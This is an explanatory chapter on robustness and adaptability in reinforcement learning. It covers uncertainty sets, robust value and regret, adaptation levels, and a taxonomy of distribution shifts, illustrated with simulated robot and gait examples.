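# Robustness and Adaptability in Reinforcement Learning

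## Agents, models and the world they are deployed in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that controls something such as a robot or a game character, learns how to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent often does most of its learning under different conditions from those it works in. For example, a walking robot trains in a simulator and then walks on real floors, and a controller tuned on a new machine keeps running as the machine wears. Robustness and adaptability are two ways of coping with this difference. A robust agent has one way of acting that still works tolerably when conditions are not as expected, while an adaptable agent changes how it acts once it has learned from experience what the conditions are.

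### The decision problem

The Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motorised joints, is a standard test case in reinforcement learning. Its *state* is everything that affects what happens next, namely the angles and speeds of the joints and the position and speed of the body. An *observation* is the part of the state that the sensors measure. An *action* is a set of torques, one for each joint. The *reward* is a number that the designer assigns to each step, and here it rises with forward speed.

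The *transition dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state s′, given the current state s and action a, written p(s′ | s, a). For the Half-Cheetah, they depend on limb masses, joint friction and the feet's contact with the ground. Control engineers usually write these dynamics as a fixed law plus a disturbance (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*). States, actions, transition dynamics and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state, the past does not help predict the future.

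A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It earns a *return*, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The *value* of a policy in a given state is the average return from following the policy from that state. This average covers all the outcomes possible under the dynamics, so the value depends on the dynamics as well as the policy.

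Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot's fast gait earns a reward of 1 per step, a fall ends the run, and the robot falls with probability q at each step. The gait's value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of still being upright, V = 1 + γ(1 − q)V, which gives V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − q)). With γ = 0.99, the fast gait has a value of about 91 on a floor with good grip (q = 0.001) and about 17 on a slick floor (q = 0.05). A slow gait that earns 0.5 per step and falls with probability 0.001 on either floor has a value of about 45. An agent trained only on good grip will therefore learn the fast gait, which is the worse choice on the slick floor.

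### The nominal model

The *nominal model* is the dynamics the agent trained on or plans with, which may differ from the true dynamics. It is often a simulator. Simulated robots can fall a million times without damage, and many can train in parallel, but Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that accurate simulators are hard to build for settings with complicated contacts, varied objects or people. Engineers call the resulting problems on real hardware the sim-to-real gap. According to Vernade and colleagues, many widely used algorithms treat the simulator as part of the environment and do not plan with it, so nothing in the training distinguishes what is true of the world from what is true only of the simulator.

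Engineers can also build a nominal model by estimating the parameters of the true dynamics from recorded motion, which is called *system identification*. In the simplest case, they assume that the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, s′ = As + Ba plus noise, and use least squares to find the matrices A and B that minimize the one-step prediction error. Vernade and colleagues fitted such a model to the Half-Cheetah's joints from 200,000 steps of running. The effect of feet striking the ground is not linear, and the model's predictions strayed so far from the real motion that the team had to reset it to the true state at every step.

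An agent's model can be wrong from the start, even if nothing in the world has changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this error, called model bias, from a change in the environment. The distinction matters because better modelling or more data from the same world can correct a biased model, whereas after a real change the old data may be misleading.

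Finally, a nominal model can be implicit in what training produces. "Model-free" methods have no explicit model of the dynamics. Vernade and colleagues used one such method, soft actor-critic, on the Half-Cheetah. It keeps up to 100,000 recent transitions in a replay buffer and updates the policy on random batches of them. They observe that the buffer itself can be read as a model, since it records which state followed each state and action. After training, the buffer can be discarded, leaving only the policy.

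How much of the dynamics is still in there? Quite a lot, if the agent is general enough. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that one can recover the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is good at a wide range of goals. The proof works by interrogation. Offer the agent two goals that begin with different actions: either try action a in state s many times and see the outcome s′ at most k times, or try it as often and see s′ more than k times. A competent agent goes for the likelier one. As k rises its first action flips, and the flipping point gives away the probability P of that outcome. If the agent can handle goals made of n sub-goals in sequence, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the estimate misses P by at most

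√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.075.

The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed and unchanging environment and an agent that does not randomise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that randomise and to partially observed environments. The theorem still implies little about a policy with a single task, and Richens and colleagues show that no procedure can recover anything useful from agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. The Half-Cheetah's policy may therefore respond well to the joints it trained with without containing a usable description of them.

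Such a policy can fail abruptly. Vernade and colleagues trained one for a million steps and then deployed it unchanged. After 200,000 steps of deployment, they halved the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might, and performance dropped drastically because the torques no longer suited the looser joints. The gait itself was still good, since the same sequence of joint angles would have kept the robot running. This is a tutorial demonstration on one simulated robot, but it shows that a change in a single physical quantity can be enough to cause such a failure.

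### Chance and ignorance

Even on the floor with good grip, the fast gait fails about once in a thousand steps. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance. It is part of the dynamics, so an agent that knew the dynamics perfectly would still face it. Uncertainty about which floor the agent is on is epistemic, meaning it comes from ignorance. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

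With more data, the agent can learn which floor it is on, but the data doesn't change the probability of falling on that floor. Suppose the agent begins by giving the two floors equal odds, then runs a hundred steps at the fast gait without falling. The probability of this is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, on the floor with good grip, and 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, on the slick floor. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the floor is slick falls from one half to under 1%. If the floor does have good grip, the risk of falling on the next step is still one in a thousand.

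The data have to be informative, though. If the robot had kept to the slow gait, which falls equally often on both floors, a million steps would not have changed the odds. Young (2026) proves a general version of this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In Young's construction, all the training data come from a region where the unknown factor has no effect, so adding more of them doesn't reduce the ignorance, but a single observation from elsewhere removes it entirely. An agent gathers its data by acting, so if its policy is cautious, it may never resolve its uncertainty.

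Whether uncertainty is due to chance or ignorance also depends on what the agent measures. A joint that sticks now and then looks random until a temperature sensor shows that it sticks when cold. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes of data that overlap until a second feature is added. However, *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification, explains that more features tend to lower the uncertainty due to chance but typically raise the uncertainty due to ignorance.

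### Unknown dynamics as a hidden part of the state

Real sensors seldom measure the whole state. A *partially observable* Markov decision process accounts for this with a rule for how observations arise from states. If the Half-Cheetah's sensors give only the speed at which each joint turns, a single reading does not determine the posture, but the agent can work out the angles from the history of readings by adding up the speeds over time. Zhu therefore defines a policy in general as a rule that takes the whole history of observations and actions, and points out that history remains useful even when the physical state is fully observed, as long as the agent does not know the dynamics.

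The reason is that unknown dynamics behave like one more hidden part of the state. Someone who picks up an unfamiliar bat can see where it is and how it moves, but has to swing it to learn how it handles. That example comes from Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, who gave the idea a compact form. Write μ for the unknown physical quantities, such as the weight of the bat or the friction of a joint, and the dynamics become p(s′ | s, a, μ). The agent sees s and holds a *belief* about μ, a probability distribution over the possible dynamics, which it updates after every transition:

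new belief in μ ∝ p(s′ | s, a, μ) × old belief in μ.

This is the calculation about the two floors, repeated at each step.

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris make two assumptions that keep the problem manageable: a limited number of hidden quantities fully determines the dynamics, and those quantities stay constant until a new task begins, with the agent able to tell when that happens. A bearing that wears out mid-run breaks the second assumption, making the dynamics *non-stationary* and old evidence about μ outdated. Even when the dynamics are stationary, planning with beliefs is provably intractable in general, as Vernade and colleagues note, although approximate methods often do well in practice.

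### Parameters and memory

An agent can store what it has learned about the dynamics in its policy's parameters or in its memory. The *parameters* are the numbers set by training, such as the weights of a neural network. The *memory* is whatever the agent carries forward from earlier steps of the run. Designers may give an agent memory by feeding it the last few observations, keeping a running average, or using a recurrent network, whose internal activity at one step is part of its input at the next. Since the history contains the same information as the belief, a recurrent policy can respond to evidence about the dynamics without computing a belief explicitly.

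Vernade and colleagues got their lubricated robot working again by adjusting a controller parameter, without changing the trained network's weights. In this version, the network output desired joint angles, and a simple lower-level controller converted them into torques. When the damping changed, an automatic rule adjusted how strongly that controller responded to joint speed until the joints again behaved much as they had in training. A recurrent network could in principle adapt without any parameter changing, because a torque that swung a joint further than usual would alter the network's internal activity, and therefore the next torque.

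A *fixed* policy responds only to the current observation and does not change with experience in deployment, while the behaviour of an *adaptive* policy depends on that experience, through memory or updated parameters. A policy with frozen weights can therefore still be adaptive if it uses memory. Memory commonly starts blank in each run, whereas parameter changes last until something resets them.

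### Two answers to an uncertain plant

Control engineers faced this problem long before reinforcement learning had a name. They call the system under control the *plant*, and because nobody knows its equations exactly, they have developed two approaches. Robust control fixes one controller in advance and requires it to behave acceptably across a range of plants and disturbances. Designing for the nominal model alone can be dangerous, and a 1978 paper by John Doyle reported that a standard class of optimal controllers has no guaranteed stability margins. Adaptive control adjusts the controller while it runs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces it to the autopilots of the 1950s, when high-performance aircraft flew in such varied conditions that constant settings might have confined them to a small part of their range. It also cites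 a 1957 definition of an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Some early designs could go unstable, and later engineers worked to make adaptive controllers robust as well. The robot on an unknown floor faces the same choice. The slow gait is worth 45 on any floor and the fast one 91 or 17, depending on the floor. An agent that tested the floor first might come close to the better figure each time, provided it did not fall during the test. When should an agent commit in advance to behaviour that works everywhere, when should it identify its environment and adapt, and how can a test show which of the two it is doing?

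## What robustness and adaptability mean

A walking robot copes with some conditions and not others, and researchers have to decide what counts as coping. They therefore define robustness relative to an *uncertainty set*, the collection of possible dynamics that a policy should cope with, and a performance measure, which turns the policy's results across that set into a single score. For the Half-Cheetah, the set might contain every joint damping from half to twice the nominal value.

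### Robust value and robust regret

The most common measure is the worst case. Write V_P(π) for the value of policy π, from a given starting state, when the true dynamics are P, and write U for the uncertainty set. The *robust value* of the policy is the lowest value it gets from any dynamics in the set:

V_rob(π) = min over P in U of V_P(π).

A policy is robust over U at level c if its robust value is at least c, so robustness is a matter of degree. It also depends on U, since adding dynamics to U can lower a policy's robust value but never raise it. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) states the standard problem as finding the stationary policy with the highest robust value, where a stationary policy is one that applies the same rule at every step.

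A low robust value can mean that the policy is poor, but it can also mean that the set contains dynamics under which every policy does badly. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, note that robust value does not separate these cases. They turn instead to *robust regret*, the policy's largest shortfall from the best policy for the true dynamics:

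Regret(π) = max over P in U of [V*_P − V_P(π)],

where V*_P is the value of the best policy for dynamics P.

The two measures can favour different policies. Take the earlier robot with a fast and a slow gait, and suppose that it has no others. To one decimal place, the figures are:

| | Value with good grip | Value on the slick floor | Robust value | Robust regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gait | 91.0 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
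| Slow gait | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 |

The slow gait has the better robust value, and the fast gait has the better (lower) robust regret. On a floor so slippery that the robot always falls at the first step, it earns 1 with the fast gait and 0.5 with the slow one. Adding this floor to the set lowers the robust values to those amounts, so the fast gait now has the better robust value, even though the choice of gait hardly matters on that floor. The regrets stay at 28.7 for the fast gait and 45.5 for the slow one, because no gait could have done much better there.

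Regret also has drawbacks. An operator who needs a value of at least 40 on both of the original floors should choose the slow gait, whatever its regret. Regret is also harder to compute, because it requires the best policy for every dynamics in the set. If the uncertainty at each state and action is independent of the uncertainty at any other (an assumption called rectangularity), an algorithm can find a given policy's robust value in polynomial time. But Engelen and colleagues prove that checking whether the policy's regret stays below a threshold is coNP-hard even then, which rules out an efficient general method under standard assumptions.

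Some researchers average over the set instead of using the worst case, which *Robust Successor Features* calls overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary. In the table, a plain average gives 53.9 for the fast gait and 45.5 for the slow one, so it favors the fast gait, as regret does, while robust value favors the slow one. A compromise is to average over only the worst part of the set, say the worst tenth. Training and testing can also use different measures. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022) train policies against the worst case but score them by an average. They vary a physical quantity such as the length of a pole, plot the return against it, and divide the area under the curve by the width of the range.

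### Adaptability and its cost

An agent is adaptable if its experience in deployment causes it to perform better there. Improvement alone does not show adaptation, because a robot whose stiff joints loosen as they warm up will walk better after ten minutes even under a fixed policy. Adaptation's contribution is the difference in return between the agent and the same agent run in the same conditions without the benefit of its experience, for instance with its memory blanked or its parameter updates switched off.

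Agents can also adapt by very different means. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a review of systems in which several agents learn together, grade policies by what they need in order to cope with new conditions. Their levels apply equally well to a single agent:

| Cost | What happens in deployment | Name in Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
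| None | The policy runs unchanged on the current observation | Zero-shot reuse |
| Use of memory | The weights stay frozen, but actions depend on what has happened so far | Context conditioning |
| Parameter updates | The agent goes on learning from data gathered in the new conditions | Fine-tuning or online adaptation |
| Retraining | Engineers train a new policy for the new conditions | Full retraining |

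The left and right columns do not match exactly. Hu and colleagues describe zero-shot reuse as the strongest form of adaptability, provided that the evaluator specifies the change in conditions. Under the causal definition it is not adaptability, since nothing that happens in deployment improves the policy. The disagreement is about terminology, because Hu and colleagues use "adaptability" for everything a policy can do about a specified change, including what most authors call robustness. Context conditioning is also broader than memory, because it includes information that somebody supplies. A robot told "the floor is icy" may walk well on ice without having learned anything from experience. Full retraining is at the far end of the scale, and as the review notes, success after it is no evidence that the original policy was adaptable.

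The levels describe the kind of change an agent makes, but not how much experience it needs or how much reward it loses while adapting. A frozen network with memory might recognize ice after one step or never. A claim about adaptability should therefore state the level, the amount of experience, the gain and the set of conditions.

### Published definitions

The term "robust reinforcement learning" goes back to Morimoto and Doya's 2000 paper *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, which aimed for an agent that takes into account both disturbances to its inputs and errors in its model. They treat model errors as disturbances too, because a difference between the predicted state and the actual one is the same as if something had pushed the system off course. They use an imaginary opponent instead of an explicit uncertainty set. The opponent pushes the system to lower the agent's return, but incurs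 a penalty that rises with the square of the push. This penalty limits the disturbances, as the boundary of an uncertainty set would, and the lower it is, the larger the disturbances the agent has to prepare for.

Later definitions keep the idea of a hostile model but differ on what may go wrong. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, describe a robust policy as one that maximizes reward while considering a bad or even adversarial model. Their criteria cover cases where the robot executes a different action from the one it chose. *Robust Reinforcement Learning: A Review of Foundations and Recent Advances* groups methods by whether they protect against uncertainty in transitions and rewards, disturbances, actions or observations. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, collect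 earlier definitions, most of them about uncertain dynamics, and propose a broader one that covers all relevant sources of uncertainty, including any other information the agent receives.

The broad definition is a reasonable aim, but nobody can test a policy against every relevant source of uncertainty. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed benchmark results which show that one kind of robustness may imply little about another. A Half-Cheetah agent trained without noise had a return of 5,751. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to its actions cut the return to 3,790, while adding it to its observations cut the return to 901. A standard deviation of 0.10 may not be an equally severe disturbance in both places, but calling the agent "robust to noise" without saying where the noise was added would clearly mislead. Wibowo and colleagues conclude that a robustness claim should cover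 only the changes that have been tested.

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) divide methods into those that learn policies robust to variation in the environment and those that learn policies that adapt to it. They favor adaptation because a robust policy may perform worse on many variants of the environment to avoid failing on a few. In most of the adaptive methods they describe, the agent condenses its recent experience into a short numerical summary of the environment and uses it to choose actions, without changing its weights. They put methods that update the policy at test time in a separate group. In their experiment, ordinary algorithms trained on varied environments generalized better than specialized methods of either kind.

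Other authors define adaptation differently. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as moving quickly from parameters that suit the old conditions to parameters that suit the new ones. Wibowo and colleagues also count the use of interaction history as adaptation, even when the parameters stay fixed. An agent called "adaptive" in one paper may therefore be called "fixed" in another, which is a good reason to state the level.

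### The dry floor and the icy floor

A simpler invented example than the robot with two gaits makes it possible to compare fixed and adaptive policies exactly. The floor is either dry or icy, and the robot's sensors read the same on both. At every step it chooses one of three gaits:

| | Dry floor | Icy floor |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gait | 1 | 0 |
| Ice gait | 0 | 1 |
| Shuffle | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A slip costs nothing beyond the lost point, and the return is the plain sum of the scores.

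Because the observation carries no information about the floor, a fixed policy can do no more than settle how often to use each gait. Suppose it uses the fast gait with probability f, the ice gait with probability i and the shuffle with probability s, where f + i + s = 1. Its expected score per step is f + 0.6s on the dry floor and i + 0.6s on the icy one. The lower of these cannot exceed their average, which is

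(f + i)/2 + 0.6s = 0.5(1 − s) + 0.6s = 0.5 + 0.1s.

This is at most 0.6, and it reaches 0.6 only when s = 1. No fixed policy, randomized or not, can guarantee more than the shuffle does.

If the floor stays the same, a robot that remembers its score can do better than the shuffle. It tries the fast gait for one step. If it scores 1, the floor is dry and it keeps that gait. If it scores 0, the floor is icy and it switches to the ice gait for good. It loses nothing on the dry floor and 1 point in total on the icy one, so over 100 steps it scores at least 99 points, compared with 60 for the shuffle. Its regret, or shortfall from the best gait for the floor, is at most 1 point, while the shuffle's is 40 on both floors. Choosing the first gait by coin toss reduces the expected loss to half a point on either floor.

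The same conflict can arise in training. In *domain randomization*, engineers train an agent in a simulator and randomize the simulator's physical or visual parameters for each episode. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) warns that if the range is too broad, the environments may need "diametrically opposed solutions" and the agent may unlearn good behaviour. In the floor example, a memoryless policy trained on equal numbers of dry and icy floors would average 0.5 with the fast gait, 0.5 with the ice gait and 0.6 with the shuffle, so training would lead it to drop the two gaits that each score 1 on one type of floor.

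Engelen and colleagues give an example with more than two possibilities. An actuator, the part of a machine that produces movement, slips by an unknown amount p between 0 and 1. The controller picks a calibration c between 0 and 1, in steps of 1/8, and succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². A controller limited to one calibration should use 1/2, which gives a worst-case regret of 1/4. If it can choose among 0, 1/2 and 1 once p is known, the worst-case regret falls to 1/16. With five evenly spaced calibrations, it falls to 1/64.

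Finding out which policy to use may take much more than one step, and those figures leave out the reward lost in the meantime. In a simulated data centre, Engelen and colleagues prepared sets of climate-control policies in advance and used a selection rule to choose among them. The worst regret they observed, on a scale where the maximum is 2,080, fell from 14.28 with one policy to 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. But with ten policies, the rule had identified the best one in only about half the runs after 10,000 trials of 100 steps each. The policy it recommended by then was nearly as good as the best, so the delay in identifying the best one matters less than it seems, but the reward lost during the trials still counts.

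### Cases that test the definitions

A recurrent network with frozen weights can adapt through its memory, and on the dry or icy floor it could follow the rule of trying and switching exactly. RL², one of the methods Packer and colleagues evaluated, gives a recurrent network the current state, its last action and its last reward, which are all the inputs the rule requires.

A network with a memory doesn't necessarily adapt to the floor, though. It might use the memory only to estimate its posture from past joint speeds, which would help on every floor. Blanking the memory would then hurt its performance even if it had learned nothing about the ice. A better test is to start the network on ice with a memory it built up on a dry floor. That memory should mislead it at first if it has learned to tell floors apart, but should make little difference if it uses memory only for posture.

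Feedback without memory can also look like adaptation. If someone shoves a deployed robot, it can step sideways to catch itself without changing its policy. The shove changes the robot's state, so its sensors now show that it is leaning, and the fixed policy already has an action for leaning. Once upright again, the robot will act just as it did before the shove.

A fixed feedback rule can even cope with a lasting change in the dynamics. Morimoto and Doya trained a controller to swing a pendulum upright, with the torque depending only on the pendulum's current angle and speed. It learned with a 1 kg pendulum and then succeeded with a 3 kg one that had thirty times the friction, while a standard controller failed. The robust controller did not adapt, because it did not detect the change and kept using the same rule. Its robustness made it worse on the original pendulum, where it needed more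 swings than the standard controller. This drawback is not inevitable, since Tessler and colleagues found that training simulated robots against interference with their actions improved performance even without interference.

A policy that performs equally badly everywhere would count as robust under a definition based only on stability. Wibowo and colleagues found such cases, which they describe as persistent poor performance, in published tests of simulated robotic hands. One method, VRL3, succeeded about 90% of the time in its training scene but never succeeded after the colours changed, whether the change was mild or severe. Robust value avoids counting such a policy as robust because it depends on the level of performance, not on how much it varies. Robust regret also takes into account how well other policies could do. Another method still succeeded 60% of the time under the severe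 colour change, so VRL3's shortfall from the best possible policy must be at least 60 percentage points.

Percentage losses can mislead in a similar way, because a method can lose a larger share of its return and still perform better. In a driving simulator under the hardest weather, the return of a method called DrQ fell 40%, from 38 to 23. The return of another method, SRM, fell 51%, from 92 to 45, but was still about twice DrQ's.

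The most awkward case is a policy that does well in its worst case because it adapts. *Online Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Echo State Networks for Non-Stationary Dynamics* (2026) tested Half-Cheetah agents at four levels of ground friction, from nominal to ten times nominal. A standard soft actor-critic agent had a return of 6,541 at nominal friction and 3,054 at the highest. A second agent, which added an echo state network (a kind of recurrent network) that adapted online, had returns of 5,046 and 3,777. Both agents did worst at the highest friction, where the adaptive agent's return was 24% higher than the standard agent's, but its return at nominal friction was 23% lower. The two agents also differ in design, so measuring how much of the gain came from adaptation would require running the adaptive agent with its online updates switched off.

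The paper presents these results as a test of robustness, and the formula for robust value supports that usage because it doesn't require π to be a fixed policy. Researchers add that restriction when they search only among stationary policies, as in the standard problem. Over 100 steps on the dry or icy floor, the highest robust value is 60 among fixed policies and at least 99 among policies with memory.

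### Opposites, separate axes, or means and end

Whether robustness and adaptability are opposites depends on how robustness is defined. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez quote a general definition from Wikipedia, which describes a robust system as one that resists change without adapting its initial configuration. By that definition, a system can't be both robust and adaptive, just as a policy can't be both fixed and adaptive. The two can also conflict in practice. At any given step, the robot can either shuffle for a guaranteed 0.6 or try a gait that will reveal what the floor is like, but not both.

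Over a whole run, robustness and adaptability look more like separate axes. Wibowo and colleagues therefore measure how well an agent copes at the moment conditions change separately from how much it improves afterwards. A robot that always shuffles copes at once but never improves. One that starts with the fast gait on ice and then adapts scores nothing at first but later does as well as possible. One that always uses the fast gait has neither quality. If shuffling revealed how slippery the floor was, a robot could have both qualities by shuffling first and then changing its gait to suit the floor.

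If robustness means a high robust value, adaptation and caution are both ways to achieve it. This reading fits the formulas best, and it is the most useful to a designer because it leaves the choice of method open. It doesn't cover every use of adaptation, which can also raise the return on a floor where performance was already acceptable. Caution can also support adaptation, because a robot must avoid breaking to keep learning. In the literature, "robust" usually describes a fixed policy prepared for the worst case. In that narrower sense, robustness and adaptability are competing approaches, but a designer can combine them. The climate-control system did this by using experience to choose among fixed policies.

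### Generalization and safety

Generalization is good performance in conditions the agent did not encounter in training. Packer and colleagues distinguish interpolation, where test conditions resemble those in training, from extrapolation, where they fall outside the training range. Generalization is therefore defined relative to the training conditions, while robustness is defined over an uncertainty set, which may include those conditions. For example, a policy trained on dry and icy floors that performs acceptably on both is robust over those two conditions, but it has not generalized to anything new. If a policy trained only on dry floors copes with gravel but falls over on ice, it has generalized to gravel but is not robust over a set that includes ice.

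Adaptation is one way to generalize. An agent may succeed in an unfamiliar environment because its original policy happens to work there or because it learns on the spot. Hu and colleagues complain that researchers often report generalization without specifying whether success came from the unchanged policy, context, fine-tuning or retraining.

Safety is a looser term. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez find four meanings of "safe" reinforcement learning in the literature: performing consistently, keeping within set constraints, pursuing the objective that people actually intend, and allowing people to intervene. Only the first is close to robustness, because an agent can have a high robust value for a reward that omits something important. A delivery robot that reaches its destination on every kind of floor by pushing through pedestrians is robust with respect to delivery times, but it is unsafe.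 Conversely, a robot that never leaves its charging station may satisfy every safety constraint but have a robust value of zero.

Researchers usually formalize constraints with a *constrained* Markov decision process, in which the agent maximizes its return while keeping one or more separate costs below fixed limits. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its battery runs out. A route that stays within the limit in the nominal model may exceed it in a headwind, so a constraint that must hold in deployment has to hold across an uncertainty set of dynamics.

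Constraints can also prevent an agent from getting the experience it needs to adapt. In the floor example, a step with the wrong gait loses one point. But if a slip on ice could injure a bystander, a strict limit on slips would rule out trying the fast gait on an unknown floor, even though trying it and switching if needed has the higher robust value.

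## Where disturbances and model errors come from

A designer who defines an uncertainty set has to decide what can go wrong. A walking robot may start in an unusual posture, get wrong sensor readings or carry a load that nobody simulated. Its model can also be wrong even when the environment hasn't changed.

### Five places where a shift can start

In June 2026, Wibowo and colleagues proposed a taxonomy built on a single step of interaction. The joint probability of the state s, observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r is a product of five factors:

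p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

The last two factors do not include the observation because, once the state and action are fixed, misreading the floor does not change it. The first factor is a separate source of trouble only at the start of an episode, when it is the initial state distribution p(s₀). The dynamics produce every later state.

A shift is a change in the mechanism behind at least one factor. The right-hand column below lists the changes Wibowo and colleagues made, one at a time, in a 30-by-30 grid world.

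| Component | A shift on a walking robot | A shift in the grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state, p(s₀) | The robot starts lying on its side | The agent starts on the right side, not at the bottom |
| Observation, p(o \| s) | A knock leaves the camera tilted | The agent's view slides by one cell along both axes |
| Execution of the policy, p(a \| s, o) | A cheaper chip rounds the network's outputs | The program rounds the scores that decide the action |
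| Transition dynamics, p(s′ \| s, a) | The floor ices over | Obstacles that stood still move one cell per step |
| Reward, p(r \| s, a, s′) | The operator starts to charge for energy | The target earns 1 instead of 10, and each move costs 0.1 instead of 0.0001 |

A shift is a change in the mechanisms that generate an agent's experience. An agent that improves through learning will visit new states, but this alone is not a shift because those mechanisms stay the same. Not all movement in the environment is a shift either. If obstacles always advance one cell per step, each observation differs from the last, but a shift occurs only when that rule changes.

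Execution is the least familiar of the five components, because the policy's parameters stay the same and only the system that computes its actions differs. This difference causes problems when language models are trained by reinforcement learning, where the model is the policy and each word fragment it produces is an action. One program generates the text and another computes the updates. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that both load the same parameters but round numbers and order sums differently, so they assign different probabilities to the same fragment. The problem is worse in models that route each fragment to a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny numerical difference can change the route. Parameters tuned under the training program may therefore not be the best for the program that runs the model afterwards. *Defeating the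 Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) calls the resulting loss the deployment gap.

### When the change happens

The taxonomy's second axis is timing. A change can occur between training and deployment, as when a robot trains without a backpack but is deployed with one. It can also occur during a run, as when someone puts the backpack on the robot while it is walking. Both happen when a robot trained in simulation moves to real hardware and the hardware then wears. Any of the five components can change at either time, so Wibowo and colleagues specify a shift by naming both the component and the timing.

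*STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025), a benchmark built on Atari games, distinguishes sudden, gradual and recurring drift during a run. On a robot, these might be a spring that snaps, a bearing that wears and a joint that stiffens every cold morning. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark, can apply a disturbance at every step, once per episode or at other intervals. The interval matters for adaptation because a wind that holds for a whole episode is worth identifying, but if the wind changes independently at every step, an agent can learn only how strong it tends to be.

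### A wrong model or a changed world

Wibowo and colleagues count a change in the world as a shift, but not a bias in the model. The distinction is less clear for simulators, because an agent trained in a faulty simulator meets different dynamics in deployment. Their taxonomy therefore classes a mismatch between a simulated and a real pendulum as a shift in dynamics. It is more practical to sort the causes by whether more data would remove the error.

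A model learned from too little data can miss rare falls. With its fast gait, the robot falls about once in a thousand steps on a floor with good grip. A model that estimates the risk by counting falls over 1,000 steps has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of counting none and predicting that the robot never falls. After 10,000 steps, the chance of that mistake is less than 1 in 20,000. More data doesn't prevent the falls, so a model still has to represent them as chance. Barsainyan and colleagues found that two learned models, DreamerV3 and STORM, greatly underestimated how much outcomes varied in games with added random events.

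Data helps less when a simulator omits an effect. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) lists many such omissions, including flexible limbs, play in the gears, heat and wear. For example, a motor's torque depends on the battery's voltage, which sags under load and varies with temperature and age, so a robot that accelerates hard may get less torque than it did in simulation. System identification can correct a wrong friction coefficient if the simulator has the right equation. No choice of coefficient will make up for a missing equation, but engineers can use the same recordings to train a second model that corrects the simulator's output.

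Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, gives a bound that separates the two kinds of error in a simple setting. A learner makes one-step decisions by choosing a reward predictor from a fixed family, and the resulting policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

2√(C(ε + ε_approx)).

Here ε is the error due to limited data or incomplete fitting, ε_approx is the error of the best predictor in the family, and C is larger when the data cover some actions poorly. With C = 2 and both errors at 0.01, the bound is 0.4. Unlimited data would remove ε but lower the bound only to 0.28, and lowering it further requires a better family of predictors.

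A learned model can also be accurate on its training data but wrong elsewhere. For example, recordings of walking give a model no evidence about jumping. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits the error in a policy's predicted value into the model's bias on the recorded data and the distance between that policy and the one that collected the data. More walking data reduces only the bias, while reducing the distance requires some jumping data. Planning makes the problem worse because a planner searches for actions with high predicted returns and will find those whose returns the model overestimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this model exploitation.

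Wear and added load change the dynamics, so more data from before the change would make the model more confident but no more accurate. New data can remove the error if the dynamics then stay constant. For example, a robot that picks up a box of constant weight can infer the weight from its own motion. If a bearing keeps wearing, the estimate will always lag somewhat behind the true dynamics. Whether the dynamics count as changing depends on what the state includes. Saleh (2023), in *Should Models Be Accurate?*, prefers to speak of a "seemingly changing" world, because it would not look changed to an observer who could see all of it. If the state included the condition of the bearing, one fixed law could describe its decay, but an agent that cannot measure that condition still has to cope with the drift.

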